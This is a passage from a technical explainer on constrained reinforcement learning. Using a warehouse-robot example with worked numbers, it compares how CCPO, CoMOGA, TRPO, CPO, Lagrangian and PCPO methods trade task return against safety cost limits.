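F(z) = E[u_0 + γw_1u_1 + γ²w_2u_2 + …], with w_{t+1} = w_t(1 − u_t) and w_0 = 1.

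If u_t were the chance that the trip ends in an accident at step t, the weight w_t would be the chance that the robot reaches step t. F therefore never exceeds 1, however many steps are unsafe. If u takes only the values 0 and 1, F is the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation.

In an earlier example, a robot moving at 2 metres per second towards a person 1.5 metres away hits them after 1 second, even under full braking. If the controller acts ten times per second and γ is 0.99, the collision is 10 steps away and F is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, even though u is still zero. F is 0 only in states from which the policy will, with probability 1, never leave the safe states.

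The algorithm does not have to follow each path to its end, because F satisfies a one-step equation:

F(z) = u(z) + γ(1 − u(z)) E[F(z′)],

where z′ is the next state. Hao and colleagues train a neural network to make the two sides agree. The difference between F(z) and the right-hand side for the action actually taken is the risk advantage, which is positive if the action led somewhere less risky than the policy's usual choice. Putting the risk advantage into the policy gradient formula gives the safety gradient s.

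This gradient is an approximation even when the network is perfect, because the algorithm leaves out the factor γ^t w_t that would weight each sample in the exact gradient. The network also learns poorly about states that the robot rarely visits. In an emergency-braking test, its estimate of the safe region followed the true boundary closely except in sparsely explored areas. The factor 1 − u(z), which scales the risk advantage, approaches zero as a violation becomes severe. The signal then fades, so a robot already pressing against someone would learn little about how to back off. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the signal is most informative for avoiding violations, not for recovering from them.

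### Why every direction inside the cone improves both objectives

When g and s conflict, CCPO calculates g⁺ and s⁺ with the same formulas as PCRPO. It then considers every vector of the form

x = αg⁺ + βs⁺ with α > 0 and β > 0.

These vectors fill the interior of a cone whose two edges run along g⁺ and s⁺. Hao and colleagues prove that each one improves both objectives to first order if g and s are nonzero and not parallel.

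By construction, g⁺ is perpendicular to s, and s⁺ is perpendicular to g. When one takes the inner product of x with g, the s⁺ term therefore drops out:

g·x = α(g·g⁺) = α(|g|² − (g·s)²/|s|²) = α|g|² sin²ψ.

In the same way, the g⁺ term drops out of the product with s:

s·x = β(s·s⁺) = β|s|² sin²ψ.

Since g and s are not parallel, sin²ψ is positive, and so are both products. ∎

In the running example, g·x = 4.5α and s·x = 1.8β, so α controls the task gain and β controls the safety gain. The edges of the cone are excluded because one of the gains is zero there. Updates along the g⁺ edge, which one-sided projection produces, improve the task and leave safety unchanged. Updates along the s⁺ edge improve safety and leave the task unchanged.

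The result is about predicted changes. Hao and colleagues go on to prove that both objectives truly improve if the step is short enough.

For given gradient lengths and weights, the factor sin²ψ makes the gains largest when the gradients are perpendicular. At 170 degrees the factor is only 0.03. When the gradients are exactly opposite, g⁺ and s⁺ are both zero and no direction improves both objectives. CCPO therefore follows s alone when sin ψ falls below a threshold. The joint guarantee does not apply to such a step, which is predicted to lower return.

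### Why a fixed mixture can fail

The cone may look unnecessary, since an algorithm could simply follow a mixture with a constant weight,

x = λg + (1 − λ)s.

Write c = −g·s, which is positive under conflict. The task improves if λ|g|² − (1 − λ)c > 0, and safety improves if (1 − λ)|s|² − λc > 0. Solving both for λ gives the range that Hao and colleagues derive:

c/(|g|² + c) < λ < |s|²/(|s|² + c).

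In the running example, c = 1, |g|² = 5 and |s|² = 2, so λ must lie between 1/6 and 2/3. Most reasonable choices would work, including an even split. If training then changes the safety gradient to s = (−2, −0.5), c rises to 4.5 and |s|² to 4.25, so λ must lie between 0.474 and 0.486.

| Task weight λ | Mixture x | Task, g·x | Safety, s·x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | (−0.2, 0.175) | −0.225 | +0.3125 |
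| 0.48 | (−0.08, 0.22) | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| 0.50 | (0, 0.25) | +0.25 | −0.125 |

The even split that worked before is now predicted to harm safety. A designer could not have chosen 0.48 in advance. As the gradients approach opposite directions, the permitted range of weights shrinks toward a single point. A small error in estimating either gradient can also move the range away from the chosen weight.

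### Choosing one direction from the cone

CCPO weights each projected gradient by the length of the other original gradient:

α = |s|/(|g| + |s|) and β = |g|/(|g| + |s|).

The lengths in the running example are |g| = 2.24 and |s| = 1.41, so α = 0.387 and β = 0.613. The direction is

x = 0.387(1.5, 1.5) + 0.613(−0.6, 1.2) ≈ (0.21, 1.32).

The robot relies almost entirely on planning its path earlier and becomes only slightly more ready to cut past people.

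These weights have a simple geometric meaning. Substituting the definitions of g⁺ and s⁺ gives

x = (1 − cos ψ)(|s|g + |g|s)/(|g| + |s|),

which points the same way as g/|g| + s/|s|. An algorithm would get CCPO's direction by scaling both gradients to length 1 and adding them. The direction lies exactly halfway between them, at 54 degrees from each in the running example. It is also a mixture λg + (1 − λ)s, with λ = 0.387, so the trouble with mixtures comes from holding the weight fixed. Because CCPO recalculates the weight at each step, λ always stays in the permitted range. For s = (−2, −0.5) it would be 0.480.

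*Gradient-Adaptive Pareto Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2023), divides the improvement differently. It starts from a standard method in multi-objective optimisation, which takes the shortest vector among all mixtures of g and s. In the running example this is (0, 1), the step that changes only how early the robot plans. The predicted gain from this step is the same for both objectives, whatever their scale, but Zhou and colleagues object that the shortest mixture leans towards the shorter gradient. They divide each gradient by its squared length before finding the shortest mixture. The predicted gains are then in the ratio |g|² to |s|², which favours the objective with the longer gradient. When the gradients conflict, this gives the same direction as PCRPO's average, although the two methods calculate it differently.

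The table compares the directions after scaling each to length 1.

| Method | Direction before scaling | Task gain | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task gradient alone | (2, 1) | 2.24 | −0.45 |
| One-sided projection | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.12 | 0 |
| PCRPO, and the rebalanced mixture of Zhou and colleagues | (0.45, 1.35) | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| CCPO | (0.21, 1.32) | 1.31 | 0.83 |
| Shortest mixture | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
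| Safety gradient alone | (−1, 1) | −0.71 | 1.41 |

Requiring safety not to get worse reduces the task gain by only about 5 per cent here, while CCPO's requirement that safety also improve reduces it by 42 per cent. Whether the larger reduction is worthwhile depends on how unsafe the robot is. At a cost of 12 with a limit of 5, the robot clearly needs the safety gain, but at a cost of 1 it may not. CCPO has no limit d, so it keeps giving up task gain for safety as long as the safety gradient is larger than a small threshold.

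Zhou and colleagues justify favouring the longer gradient by arguing that its objective is further from its best value. That is doubtful for safety costs, because the length of s depends on the units. If the designer sets the cost of each close pass at 100 instead of 1, PCRPO's direction moves almost to the edge where the task gains nothing, and the task gain per unit length falls from 1.58 to 0.03, even though the warehouse is the same. CCPO's direction does not change.

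However, the length of CCPO's update depends on scale. If s shrinks to a hundredth of its size, α falls from 0.387 to 0.006 and the predicted task gain per unit of step size falls from 1.74 to 0.03. A weak safety gradient can therefore make a plain gradient step very small, unless s is so small that the algorithm drops it and uses g alone.

Requiring joint improvement can also keep a policy above its cost limit. If the gradients are opposite while the robot's cost is 12, the shortest mixture is zero and the cost stays at 12. Zhou and colleagues therefore cap the task weight, lowering the cap when cost is not improving fast enough and raising it when return has stagnated. With their rebalanced gradients, the task weight in the running example is 2/3. A cap of 0.2 gives the direction (−0.32, 0.44), with a predicted task change of −0.2 and a safety gain of 0.76. PCRPO and CCPO also give up joint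 improvement when it can't improve safety enough, PCRPO by taking pure safety steps above the band and CCPO by falling back to s.

### More than two gradients

A real robot may have several tasks and several costs. Scaling the gradients to the same length and adding them then no longer guarantees that every objective improves. The earlier example with a third parameter had a task gradient g = (2, 1, 1), a gradient s₁ = (−1, 1, 0) for keeping away from people and a gradient s₂ = (0, −1, 0) for avoiding forklifts. Scaling all three to length 1 and adding them gives (0.11, 0.12, 0.41). The task improves and the predicted change for people is slightly positive, but the change for forklifts is −0.12. The direction (−0.2, −0.1, 1) improves all three, with gains of 0.5 for the task, 0.1 for people and 0.1 for forklifts.

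*Gradient Shaping*, or GradS, addresses conflicts among the safety gradients. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests it on top of a Lagrangian method and reports costs on a scale where 1 is the limit. On average over two simulated tasks, GradS reached a reward of 23.7 at a cost of 0.98. CRPO reached a slightly higher reward, 24.8, but its cost was 1.39. The Lagrangian method without GradS reached a reward of only 1.7 and still had a cost of 1.08, so handling several constraints badly can eliminate nearly all the reward without making the policy safe. On one of the two tasks, however, GradS exceeded the limit with a cost of 1.11, compared with 1.03 for CRPO.

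Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, deal with several task objectives as well as several costs. Their method, CoMOGA, turns each task objective into a constraint. If an algorithm may take a step of length at most ε, the most it can predict for objective i is a gain of e_i = ε|g_i|. CoMOGA asks for a share ω_i of that gain, where the user chooses the shares to reflect the importance of each objective and they add up to 1. It then looks for the shortest step that delivers them all:

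minimise |x|² subject to g_i·x ≥ ω_i e_i for every task objective i, and J_Ck + b_k·x ≤ d_k for every cost k.

Here b_k is the gradient of cost k. The algorithm can measure length with the Fisher matrix H instead of the ordinary distance. If the solution is longer than ε, the algorithm shortens it.

Suppose the robot should also save battery power, and the sharp acceleration needed to cut past people uses extra power. The two task gradients are g₁ = (2, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 0), with equal shares and ε = 0.1. An even mixture of the gradients points along (0.5, 0.5), which would speed up deliveries but waste power. CoMOGA's program gives (−0.05, 0.21), which CoMOGA shortens to (−0.023, 0.097). This step improves delivery by 0.05 and battery use by 0.02. It also lowers the cost of close passes by 0.12, so the cost constraint doesn't affect the step.

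CoMOGA requires improvement only in the task objectives and treats safety as a limit, so a safety cost may rise while it is below its limit. If the current policy violates any limit, the algorithm drops the task objectives and takes a recovery step, the shortest step predicted to satisfy all the limits. Shortening this step to length ε can leave the policy in violation, so it may need several recovery steps.

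Kim and colleagues tested the two parts of the method separately on simulated two-legged and four-legged robots. The robots had to follow a commanded velocity and save energy while keeping their balance, height and footstep timing within limits. When they replaced the task constraints, which avoid conflict between the tasks, with a weighted sum of objectives, the robots still satisfied the safety limits but achieved a poorer range of trade-offs between velocity and energy. When they replaced the explicit cost constraints with Lagrangian weights, the robots' safety became unstable during training.

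Kim and colleagues note that forbidding any task objective from getting worse may confine the trained policies to a narrow part of the possible trade-offs. For example, a robot can't give up some speed to use much less energy if every step must improve both speed and energy use.

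## Constrained policy optimisation and the trust region

The methods so far choose the direction of a policy update, and the designer usually sets its length separately. But the right direction can depend on the length. A long update that raises a robot's cost a little is acceptable if the cost is well below its limit, but not if it is just below. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) calculates direction and length together, using one limit on predicted cost and another on how far the policy moves. The second limit comes from Schulman and colleagues' trust region policy optimisation (TRPO).

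### How TRPO limits a step

TRPO's surrogate for the return of a new policy π′, given the present policy π, is

L(π′) = J(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A(z, a)],

where the states z come from the old policy's trajectories, with later visits discounted, and the actions a come from the new policy. Since the data contain only the old policy's actions, the algorithm reweights each one by the ratio π′(a | z)/π(a | z).

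In the corner example, the robot cuts close half the time, and the advantages are +2 for cutting close and −2 for going wide. If the new policy cuts close 60 per cent of the time, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and the weighted average advantage is ½(1.2 × 2) − ½(0.8 × 2) = 0.4. The predicted return therefore rises from 8 to 8.4. This prediction is exact because the robot makes only one choice. The cost surrogate is calculated from the same data. The cost advantages are +1 for cutting close and −1 for going wide, so the predicted cost rises from 2 to 2.2.

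When the robot makes several choices in a row, the surrogate can miss part of the change in expected cost. Suppose the robot takes a short cut through the packing area on 10 per cent of trips, drives fast on 10 per cent of those short cuts, and incurs a cost of 1 when it does both. Its expected cost is 0.01. If a new policy raises both probabilities to 50 per cent, the true expected cost is 0.25, but the surrogate gives 0.09. It includes the extra short cuts at the old rate of speeding (0.04) and the extra speeding on the old number of short cuts (0.04), but not the extra speeding on the extra short cuts (0.16). Schulman and colleagues likewise explain that the surrogate accounts for the first time the new policy acts differently from the old one, but not for later differences.

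They use this to prove a lower bound on the true return,

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C·D_max, with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²,

where D_max is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state and ε is the largest advantage in absolute value. The bound equals J(π) when the policy does not change. A new policy that maximises the bound therefore cannot be worse than the old one.

The trouble is the size of C. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600. In the running example, with H the identity and ½|x|² standing in for D_max, the best step would be g/C, or about (0.00005, 0.000025). TRPO replaces the penalty with a fixed limit δ on the average divergence. For small steps, the problem becomes

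maximise g·x subject to ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

With δ = 0.01, the value Schulman and colleagues used in all their experiments, the step in the running example is about 2,500 times longer. Each update has four parts:

1. The algorithm collects data with the present policy and estimates g.
2. It solves Hv = g to find the search direction v = H⁻¹g, the natural gradient.
3. It multiplies v by √(2δ/vᵀHv), which gives the longest step that the approximate divergence limit permits.
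4. It carries out a line search. It calculates the surrogate and the average divergence for the new policy and shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the divergence is at most δ.

Solving Hv = g directly is impractical for a neural network. With 4,500 parameters, H has about 20 million entries. TRPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which builds an approximate solution from products of H with vectors and never needs the whole matrix. Schulman and colleagues found that ten products were enough. They calculated these products on a tenth of the data, so the extra work was about the same as calculating one more gradient. Without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy.

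"Trust Region Policy Optimization" compared TRPO with a natural gradient method that used a fixed penalty on divergence instead of a fixed limit. After tuning, the fixed-penalty method did well on the two easier tasks, balancing a pole and swimming, but it could not make a simulated hopper or two-legged walker move forward. TRPO learned all four tasks.

TRPO has no safety constraint. A trust region limits how much behaviour changes in one update, whether or not the change is dangerous. In the running example, with steps of length at most 1, TRPO takes the step (0.894, 0.447), which raises predicted cost by 0.447 even if the robot is already over its cost limit.

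### Adding a limit on cost

Achiam and colleagues built CPO by adding a condition on the cost surrogate:

J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C(z, a)] ≤ d,

where A_C is the cost advantage and the average is the same as in TRPO's surrogate. To make the problem solvable for a neural network, they approximate it around the present policy. Write c = J_C(π) − d for the amount by which the present cost exceeds its limit, so the slack is −c. The update then solves

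maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The first condition permits every step on one side of a flat boundary, and the second permits every step inside an ellipsoid, the trust region. In the running example, g = (2, 1) and b = −s = (1, −1). If H is the identity and δ = 0.5, the trust region is a circle of radius 1. The usual δ is 0.01, which would make the steps and the amounts of slack or excess about seven times smaller, but 0.5 keeps the numbers simple.

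| Cost relative to its limit | Step x | Predicted task change, g·x | Predicted cost change, b·x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 below | (0.894, 0.447) | +2.24 | +0.45 |
| 0.2 below | (0.8, 0.6) | +2.20 | +0.20 |
| At the limit | (0.707, 0.707) | +2.12 | 0 |
| 0.2 above | (0.6, 0.8) | +2.00 | −0.20 |
| 1 above | (0, 1) | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 above | (−0.707, 0.707), a recovery step | −0.71 | −1.41 |

With a slack of 0.5, CPO takes the same step as TRPO, because that step raises predicted cost by only 0.447. With a slack of 0.2, CPO's step raises predicted cost by the full 0.2. With no slack, the step points along (1.5, 1.5), the direction that one-sided projection gives.

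When the reward and cost gradients conflict, one-sided projection and CPO agree only if the policy is exactly at the cost limit. Projection holds predicted cost constant wherever the policy is, while CPO allows it to rise when the policy is below the limit and makes it fall when the policy is above. CPO therefore enforces the limit requirement, and projection enforces the non-worsening requirement.

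When the excess is between 0 and 1.34, CPO's step also lies inside the cone of directions that raise both the task and safety objectives. Unlike in PCRPO and CCPO, the excess determines which direction in the cone the step takes. Between 1.34 and 1.41, the step still satisfies the predicted limit but lowers return. Beyond 1.41 (the square root of 2), no step in the trust region can satisfy the predicted limit.

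### Solving for the step

CPO doesn't search through the thousands of parameters directly. It solves the dual problem, which has one unknown for each constraint. With one cost limit, the unknowns are a multiplier μ for the trust region and a multiplier ν for the cost, neither of them negative. The step is

x = (1/μ) H⁻¹(g − νb).

The multiplier ν is a penalty weight on cost, and μ scales the step to fit the trust region. Define

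q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and w = bᵀH⁻¹b.

If TRPO's step already satisfies the cost limit, then ν = 0 and μ = √(q/2δ). Otherwise, provided that some step can satisfy the limit, the solution lies where the flat boundary meets the edge of the trust region, and

μ = √[(q − r²/w)/(2δ − c²/w)] and ν = (r + μc)/w.

In the running example, q = 5, r = 1 and w = 2. With a slack of 0.2, c is −0.2, so μ = √(4.5/0.98) = 2.14 and ν = (1 − 0.43)/2 = 0.286. Then g − νb = (1.71, 1.29), and dividing by μ gives (0.8, 0.6).

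The weight ν rises as the policy moves towards and past its limit. It is 0 with a slack of 0.5, 0.286 with a smaller slack, 0.5 at the limit, 0.714 with an excess of 0.2, and 2 with an excess of 1. At the limit, ν equals the weight that one-sided projection puts on the safety gradient.

When 2δ − c²/w is negative, the boundary does not cross the trust region. Every step in the region is then permitted if the policy is below the limit, so the algorithm can ignore the cost, but no step is permitted if the policy is above the limit.

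For a large network, computing H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b takes the most computation. CPO approximates both with the conjugate gradient method, so compared with TRPO it mainly adds a second gradient and a second approximate solution. With m limits, the dual has m + 1 unknowns and usually no simple formula for the solution, but it is still a small convex problem.

CPO ends each update with a line search because the linear and quadratic approximations may be wrong. The search shortens the step until the cost surrogate, calculated for the new policy on the sampled data, satisfies the limit. This works well if the policy starts within its limit, since taking no step would be acceptable. It is less useful if the policy starts above the limit, because shortening the step also shrinks the correction. With an excess of 0.2, the step (0.6, 0.8) is predicted to remove the whole excess, but half of that step would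 remove only half of it. The check also reuses data from the old policy, so it cannot detect the kind of error in the short-cut example.

Errors in the length of b matter too. One-sided projection uses only the direction of the safety gradient, but CPO also uses its length to calculate how far a step must go to remove a given excess. Suppose the robot's cost is 0.2 above its limit and the algorithm estimates b as (2, −2), twice its true length. It will take a step predicted to remove the excess, but the true cost will fall by only 0.1.

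Achiam and colleagues met this problem with their more complex robots, where overestimates of the cost gradient's length led the algorithm to take unsafe steps. They reduced the overestimates by estimating cost advantages with less weight on sampled costs far in the future and more on a learned prediction of future cost.

### Recovery steps and cost shaping

When no permitted step can satisfy the limit, CPO ignores the task and takes the step that lowers predicted cost most within the trust region:

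x = −√(2δ/w) H⁻¹b.

In the running example, the recovery step is (−0.707, 0.707), which lowers predicted cost by 1.41 and return by 0.71. Achiam and colleagues justify this direction by noting that, as the excess grows, the part of the trust region that satisfies the limit shrinks to the single point where the recovery step leads. The change from ordinary steps to recovery steps is therefore gradual, unlike CRPO's switch from one gradient to the other.

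One-sided projection cannot repair the robot with a cost of 12 and a limit of 5. If the gradients stayed the same, CPO would take four recovery steps, which would reduce the excess cost from 7 to 1.34 and lower return by about 2.8. The fifth update would then remove the rest of the predicted excess with almost no further loss of return. With δ = 0.01, the same recovery would need about 35 updates.

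Achiam and colleagues also build in a margin of safety through cost shaping, which means adding a warning signal to the cost:

C⁺ = C + Δ.

The cost C is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The bonus Δ is the predicted probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, 5 or 20 in most of the experiments. A small neural network learns to make this prediction during training. CPO then limits the total of C⁺ = C + Δ instead of the total of C. If the limit is 5 and the bonuses add 1 to the total, a policy that meets the limit has an expected total C of at most 4.

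The warning also makes the cost signal less sparse. Without it, a robot that stops just short of a person has the same cost as one that stays far away, so the data contain little information about near misses. CCPO's learned risk function serves a similar purpose. But cost shaping depends on the accuracy of the prediction, and a network that has seen few unsafe states may give no warning before the next one.

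### Conflict depends on how one measures distance

So far H has been the identity, which makes every unit change in a parameter count equally. Suppose instead that action probabilities are more sensitive to the first parameter, the robot's readiness to cut past people, so that

H = diag(4, 1).

Changing the first parameter by a given amount now produces four times the divergence of changing the second by the same amount. The natural gradient is

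H⁻¹g = (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1).

For the same objectives and policy, a step along the natural gradient improves safety, with a predicted change of s·(0.5, 1) = +0.5, whereas a step along the ordinary gradient g harms it, with a predicted change of −1.

Schulman and colleagues show that both gradients come from finding the step x of a given size that maximises g·x. The solution points along g if size means the ordinary length of x, and along H⁻¹g if it means the approximate KL divergence. Because changing the first parameter increases the divergence more than an equal change to the second, the natural gradient relies more on the second parameter, early planning, which helps both objectives.

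The units of the parameters have a similar effect. If the first parameter were replaced by one equal to twice its value, the same policies could be described, but the gradients would become g = (1, 1) and s = (−0.5, 1). Their inner product is +0.5, so the conflict would disappear without any change to the robot. The natural gradient avoids this problem because H changes with the units. An algorithm that measures steps by KL divergence should therefore test for conflict using the sign of sᵀH⁻¹g, not s·g.

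The choice of distance affects how much return and safety the algorithm gives up. With H = diag(4, 1), δ = 0.5 and the policy exactly at its limit, the natural gradient step is (0.354, 0.707). It raises return by 1.41 and lowers predicted cost by 0.35, so CPO can take it uncorrected. If the designer instead used the ordinary test, projected g to (1.5, 1.5) and scaled the result to the same trust region, the step would be (0.447, 0.447), which would raise return by only 1.34 and leave predicted cost unchanged.

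Changing the distance can create conflict as well as remove it. The task gradient (1, 2) and the safety gradient (−1, 1) do not conflict in the ordinary sense. But with H = diag(1, 4), the natural gradient for the task is (1, 0.5), and following it would lower safety by 0.5 per unit of step size. Any given step x changes safety by s·x, whatever the distance, but the distance determines which step the algorithm would take for the task alone, and hence whether that step needs correcting.

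### What the violation bound covers

After a CPO update, the policy's true cost can exceed the limit d by at most √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1,400 times ε.

The factor follows from three steps. First, the true change in cost averages cost advantages over the new policy's states, but the surrogate uses the old policy's states, so its error is at most ε/(1 − γ) times the total shift in visits. This shift is the sum over all states of the change in how often the policy visits each one. Second, Achiam and colleagues prove that the shift is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average difference in action probabilities (the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes). Third, that difference is at most √(δ/2) when the average KL divergence is δ, by a standard inequality. Multiplying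 the three factors gives the bound.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the new policy's action probabilities can differ from the old one's by about 7 per cent on average. From this, the proof derives a limit of 14 on the total change in how often the policy visits each state. But each policy's visit frequencies add up to 1, so the total change between any two policies cannot exceed 2. Using 2 instead of 14 would reduce the added term from 1,400ε to 200ε without relying on the trust region. At this discount, the limit on divergence gives a term smaller than 200ε only if δ is below about 0.0002.

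A designer could in principle tighten the guarantee by taking shorter steps, but with ε = 0.1, keeping the added term below 1 requires δ to be about 0.0000005, or 20,000 times smaller than usual. The bound applies after every update that solves the problem, and the added terms do not accumulate over training. A Lagrangian method has no comparable bound on its policies during training.

Achiam and colleagues first derive a safer version of the update, which adds a margin to the constraint for its possible error. This version would satisfy the true limit at every step if the estimates were exact and the first policy satisfied it. However, the margin allows only tiny steps. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and a slack of 0.2, a step that leaves predicted cost unchanged could have an average divergence of only about 0.00000002. They therefore replace the margin with the trust region, just as TRPO replaces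 its theoretical penalty, so the practical algorithm has only the looser bound.

Even that bound leaves out several sources of error:

- The theory assumes exact costs and advantages, but the algorithm estimates them from samples. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, make this point about both CPO and their own extension of it, which limits the probability of a costly episode instead of the average cost.
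- An average limit on divergence allows behaviour to change a great deal in rarely visited states. Since ε is the largest value over all states, it may be large even when the average change is small.
- The bound applies when a permitted step exists. For a recovery step, Tangri and Calliess prove only that the new cost is at most the present cost plus the same kind of added term. This does not guarantee that the cost will fall.

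The bound gives a reason to expect that small steps will violate the limit only slightly, but it is too loose to show that a robot is safe to work near people. In the original experiments, the discount was 0.995, which makes the bound's factor about 5,600, while the cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. The evidence that CPO kept costs near those limits is therefore empirical.

### The Circle and Gather experiments

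Achiam and colleagues tested CPO in 2017 on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the robot earned reward for moving quickly around a large circle but had to stay inside a narrow strip that contained only a small part of the circle. The strip had no walls, so the robot could detect its edges only through the cost. In Gather, the robot earned 10 points for each green apple and incurred a cost of 1 for each red bomb.

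The experiments used three robots: a simple point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The humanoid was tested only on the Circle task. Each policy was a neural network with two hidden layers, and each task had only one cost limit.

| Robot and task | Cost limit | Longest episode, in steps | Training runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, Circle | 5 | 65 | 5 |
| Ant, Circle | 10 | 500 | 10 |
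| Humanoid, Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Point mass, Gather | 0.1 | 15 | 5 |
| Ant, Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 10 |

TRPO, which did not account for the cost, exceeded the limit in every task. This confirmed that the robots could not earn the most reward while staying safe. CPO brought the cost close to its limit in every task and kept it there. For the point mass, the cost matched the limit almost exactly.

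These results mostly concern the shaped cost C⁺, because CPO limited C⁺ in every task except Gather with the point mass. In a separate comparison of the true cost, CPO nearly satisfied the limit without cost shaping, and adding shaping removed almost all of the remaining violation.

### Lagrangian methods as the alternative

The main baseline was a primal-dual method, the standard kind of Lagrangian method. It starts from a single combined objective,

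J(π) − ν(J_C(π) − d),

and changes two things in turn. The policy moves to increase the objective, and the weight ν moves to enforce the limit:

ν ← max(0, ν + α(J_C(π) − d)).

Here α is a learning rate. The weight can settle at a positive value only when the cost equals the limit.

To make the comparison fair, Achiam and colleagues gave the baseline the same trust region and the same kind of line search as CPO. Both methods step in the direction H⁻¹(g − νb), but CPO calculates the weight ν afresh at every update from the current gradients and slack, while the baseline keeps ν from the previous update and adjusts it gradually.

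In the running example, a step lowers cost only if ν is above 0.5. Suppose the robot's cost is 12, its limit is 5 and ν starts at 0. With α = 0.01, the faster of the two learning rates that Achiam and colleagues tried, ν rises by about 0.07 per update. The cost therefore keeps rising for about seven updates before the method begins to reduce it, whereas CPO would take a recovery step immediately.

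The ant's Circle runs showed this kind of delay. At first the ant could not run, so it approximately satisfied the limit with little or no penalty. At around the 350th update it learned to run and started to leave the strip. The penalty weight it needed then rose faster than the baseline could adjust, and the cost spiked well above the limit. In most tasks the baseline satisfied the limit by the end of training, but not reliably before then.

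Starting with a large weight avoids the early violations but can greatly reduce return, as Achiam and colleagues found when they tried an initial weight of 1,000 with the point mass. In Circle, the limit was 5 and the cost could not be negative, so the weight could fall by at most 0.05 per update and would need at least 20,000 updates to reach zero.

In the ant test described earlier, a fixed penalty weight of 1 was too small and a fixed weight of 5 was too large. The running example shows how a fixed weight can fail in both directions. Following g − νb raises cost if ν is below 0.5 and lowers return if ν is above 5. As with fixed mixtures of gradients, these thresholds move during training, and CPO's weight changes with them.

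CPO's advantage over Lagrangian methods did not hold up as well on harder tasks. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a larger set of simulated safety tasks. They were surprised to find that CPO performed poorly on these tasks compared with Lagrangian methods. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Achiam writes that these tests revealed the limits of CPO and led him and his collaborators to improve the Lagrangian approach instead.

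In the standard method, the penalty weight ν is a running total of past violations. This total peaks just as a high cost falls back to its limit, so the penalty pushes the cost well below the limit. The weight then shrinks too far and the cost rises again. A PID (proportional–integral–derivative) Lagrangian method, based on the controllers engineers use to regulate machines, adds two terms to the running total. The proportional term depends on the current excess and disappears as soon as the cost returns to the limit, which damps the oscillation. The derivative term responds to a rising cost, so it can increase the penalty before the cost reaches the limit. Achiam reports that this small change made training considerably more stable and robust on Safety Gym.

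## Later methods that correct the policy or reshape the trust region

CPO finds the direction and length of each step by solving one optimization problem, which has no solution when the cost is too far above its limit. It also needs repeated products with the Fisher matrix H. Later methods avoid one or both difficulties by applying the restriction elsewhere. Some correct the policy after a task step, and others change the policy the network learns to imitate, the measure of distance between policies, the penalty weight, or the action in each state.

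### Projecting the policy after a task step

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split the update into two parts. Their method, PCPO, first takes the full TRPO step and ignores cost. If the resulting policy breaks the predicted cost limit, PCPO then moves to the closest policy that satisfies it. With y for the TRPO step and c for the amount by which the present cost exceeds its limit, the combined update is

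x = y − max(0, (b·y + c)/(bᵀL⁻¹b)) L⁻¹b.

The matrix L determines how "closest" is measured. Setting L to the identity gives the straight-line distance between parameters (the L2 version), while L = H gives the approximate KL divergence (the KL version).

In the running example, where H is the identity and δ = 0.5, the TRPO step is (0.894, 0.447), which raises predicted cost by 0.447. If the policy is exactly at its cost limit, PCPO subtracts 0.224b from this step to get (0.67, 0.67). CPO's step is (0.707, 0.707), which has the same direction but is slightly longer. The predicted task gain is 2.01 for PCPO and 2.12 for CPO.

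One-sided projection changes the update's direction before the algorithm chooses the step length. PCPO takes a full-length step first and then corrects the resulting policy, which shortens the step. The step loses little length here because the gradients conflict only mildly. If they were 170 degrees apart, PCPO's step would be 0.17 long, and its task gain would be about a sixth of CPO's. Unlike one-sided projection, PCPO also accounts for slack, so it lets cost rise when the policy is below its limit.

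| Cost relative to its limit | CPO step | Task gain | PCPO step | Task gain | Length of PCPO step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 below | (0.80, 0.60) | 2.20 | (0.77, 0.57) | 2.11 | 0.96 |
| At the limit | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.12 | (0.67, 0.67) | 2.01 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 above | (0.60, 0.80) | 2.00 | (0.57, 0.77) | 1.91 | 0.96 |
| 1 above | (0, 1) | 1.00 | (0.17, 1.17) | 1.51 | 1.18 |
| 2 above | (−0.71, 0.71) | −0.71 | (−0.33, 1.67) | 1.01 | 1.70 |

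The last row shows the advantage that Yang and colleagues claim for PCPO over CPO. CPO has to take a recovery step, which lowers return and removes only 1.41 of the excess. PCPO's step is predicted to remove the whole excess and still raise return, but it leaves the trust region, whose radius is 1. With the usual δ of 0.01 and the robot's cost at 12 against a limit of 5, a single PCPO step would have an approximate divergence of about 12, more than 1,000 times the permitted amount, and the gradients give very little information about a policy that far away.

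The theory reflects this. From a policy within its limit, the KL version has the same bound on excess cost as CPO. From a policy above its limit, the bound replaces δ with

δ + c²/(2bᵀH⁻¹b).

In the example with a cost of 12, this makes the added term 35 times larger, and it was already too large to be useful.

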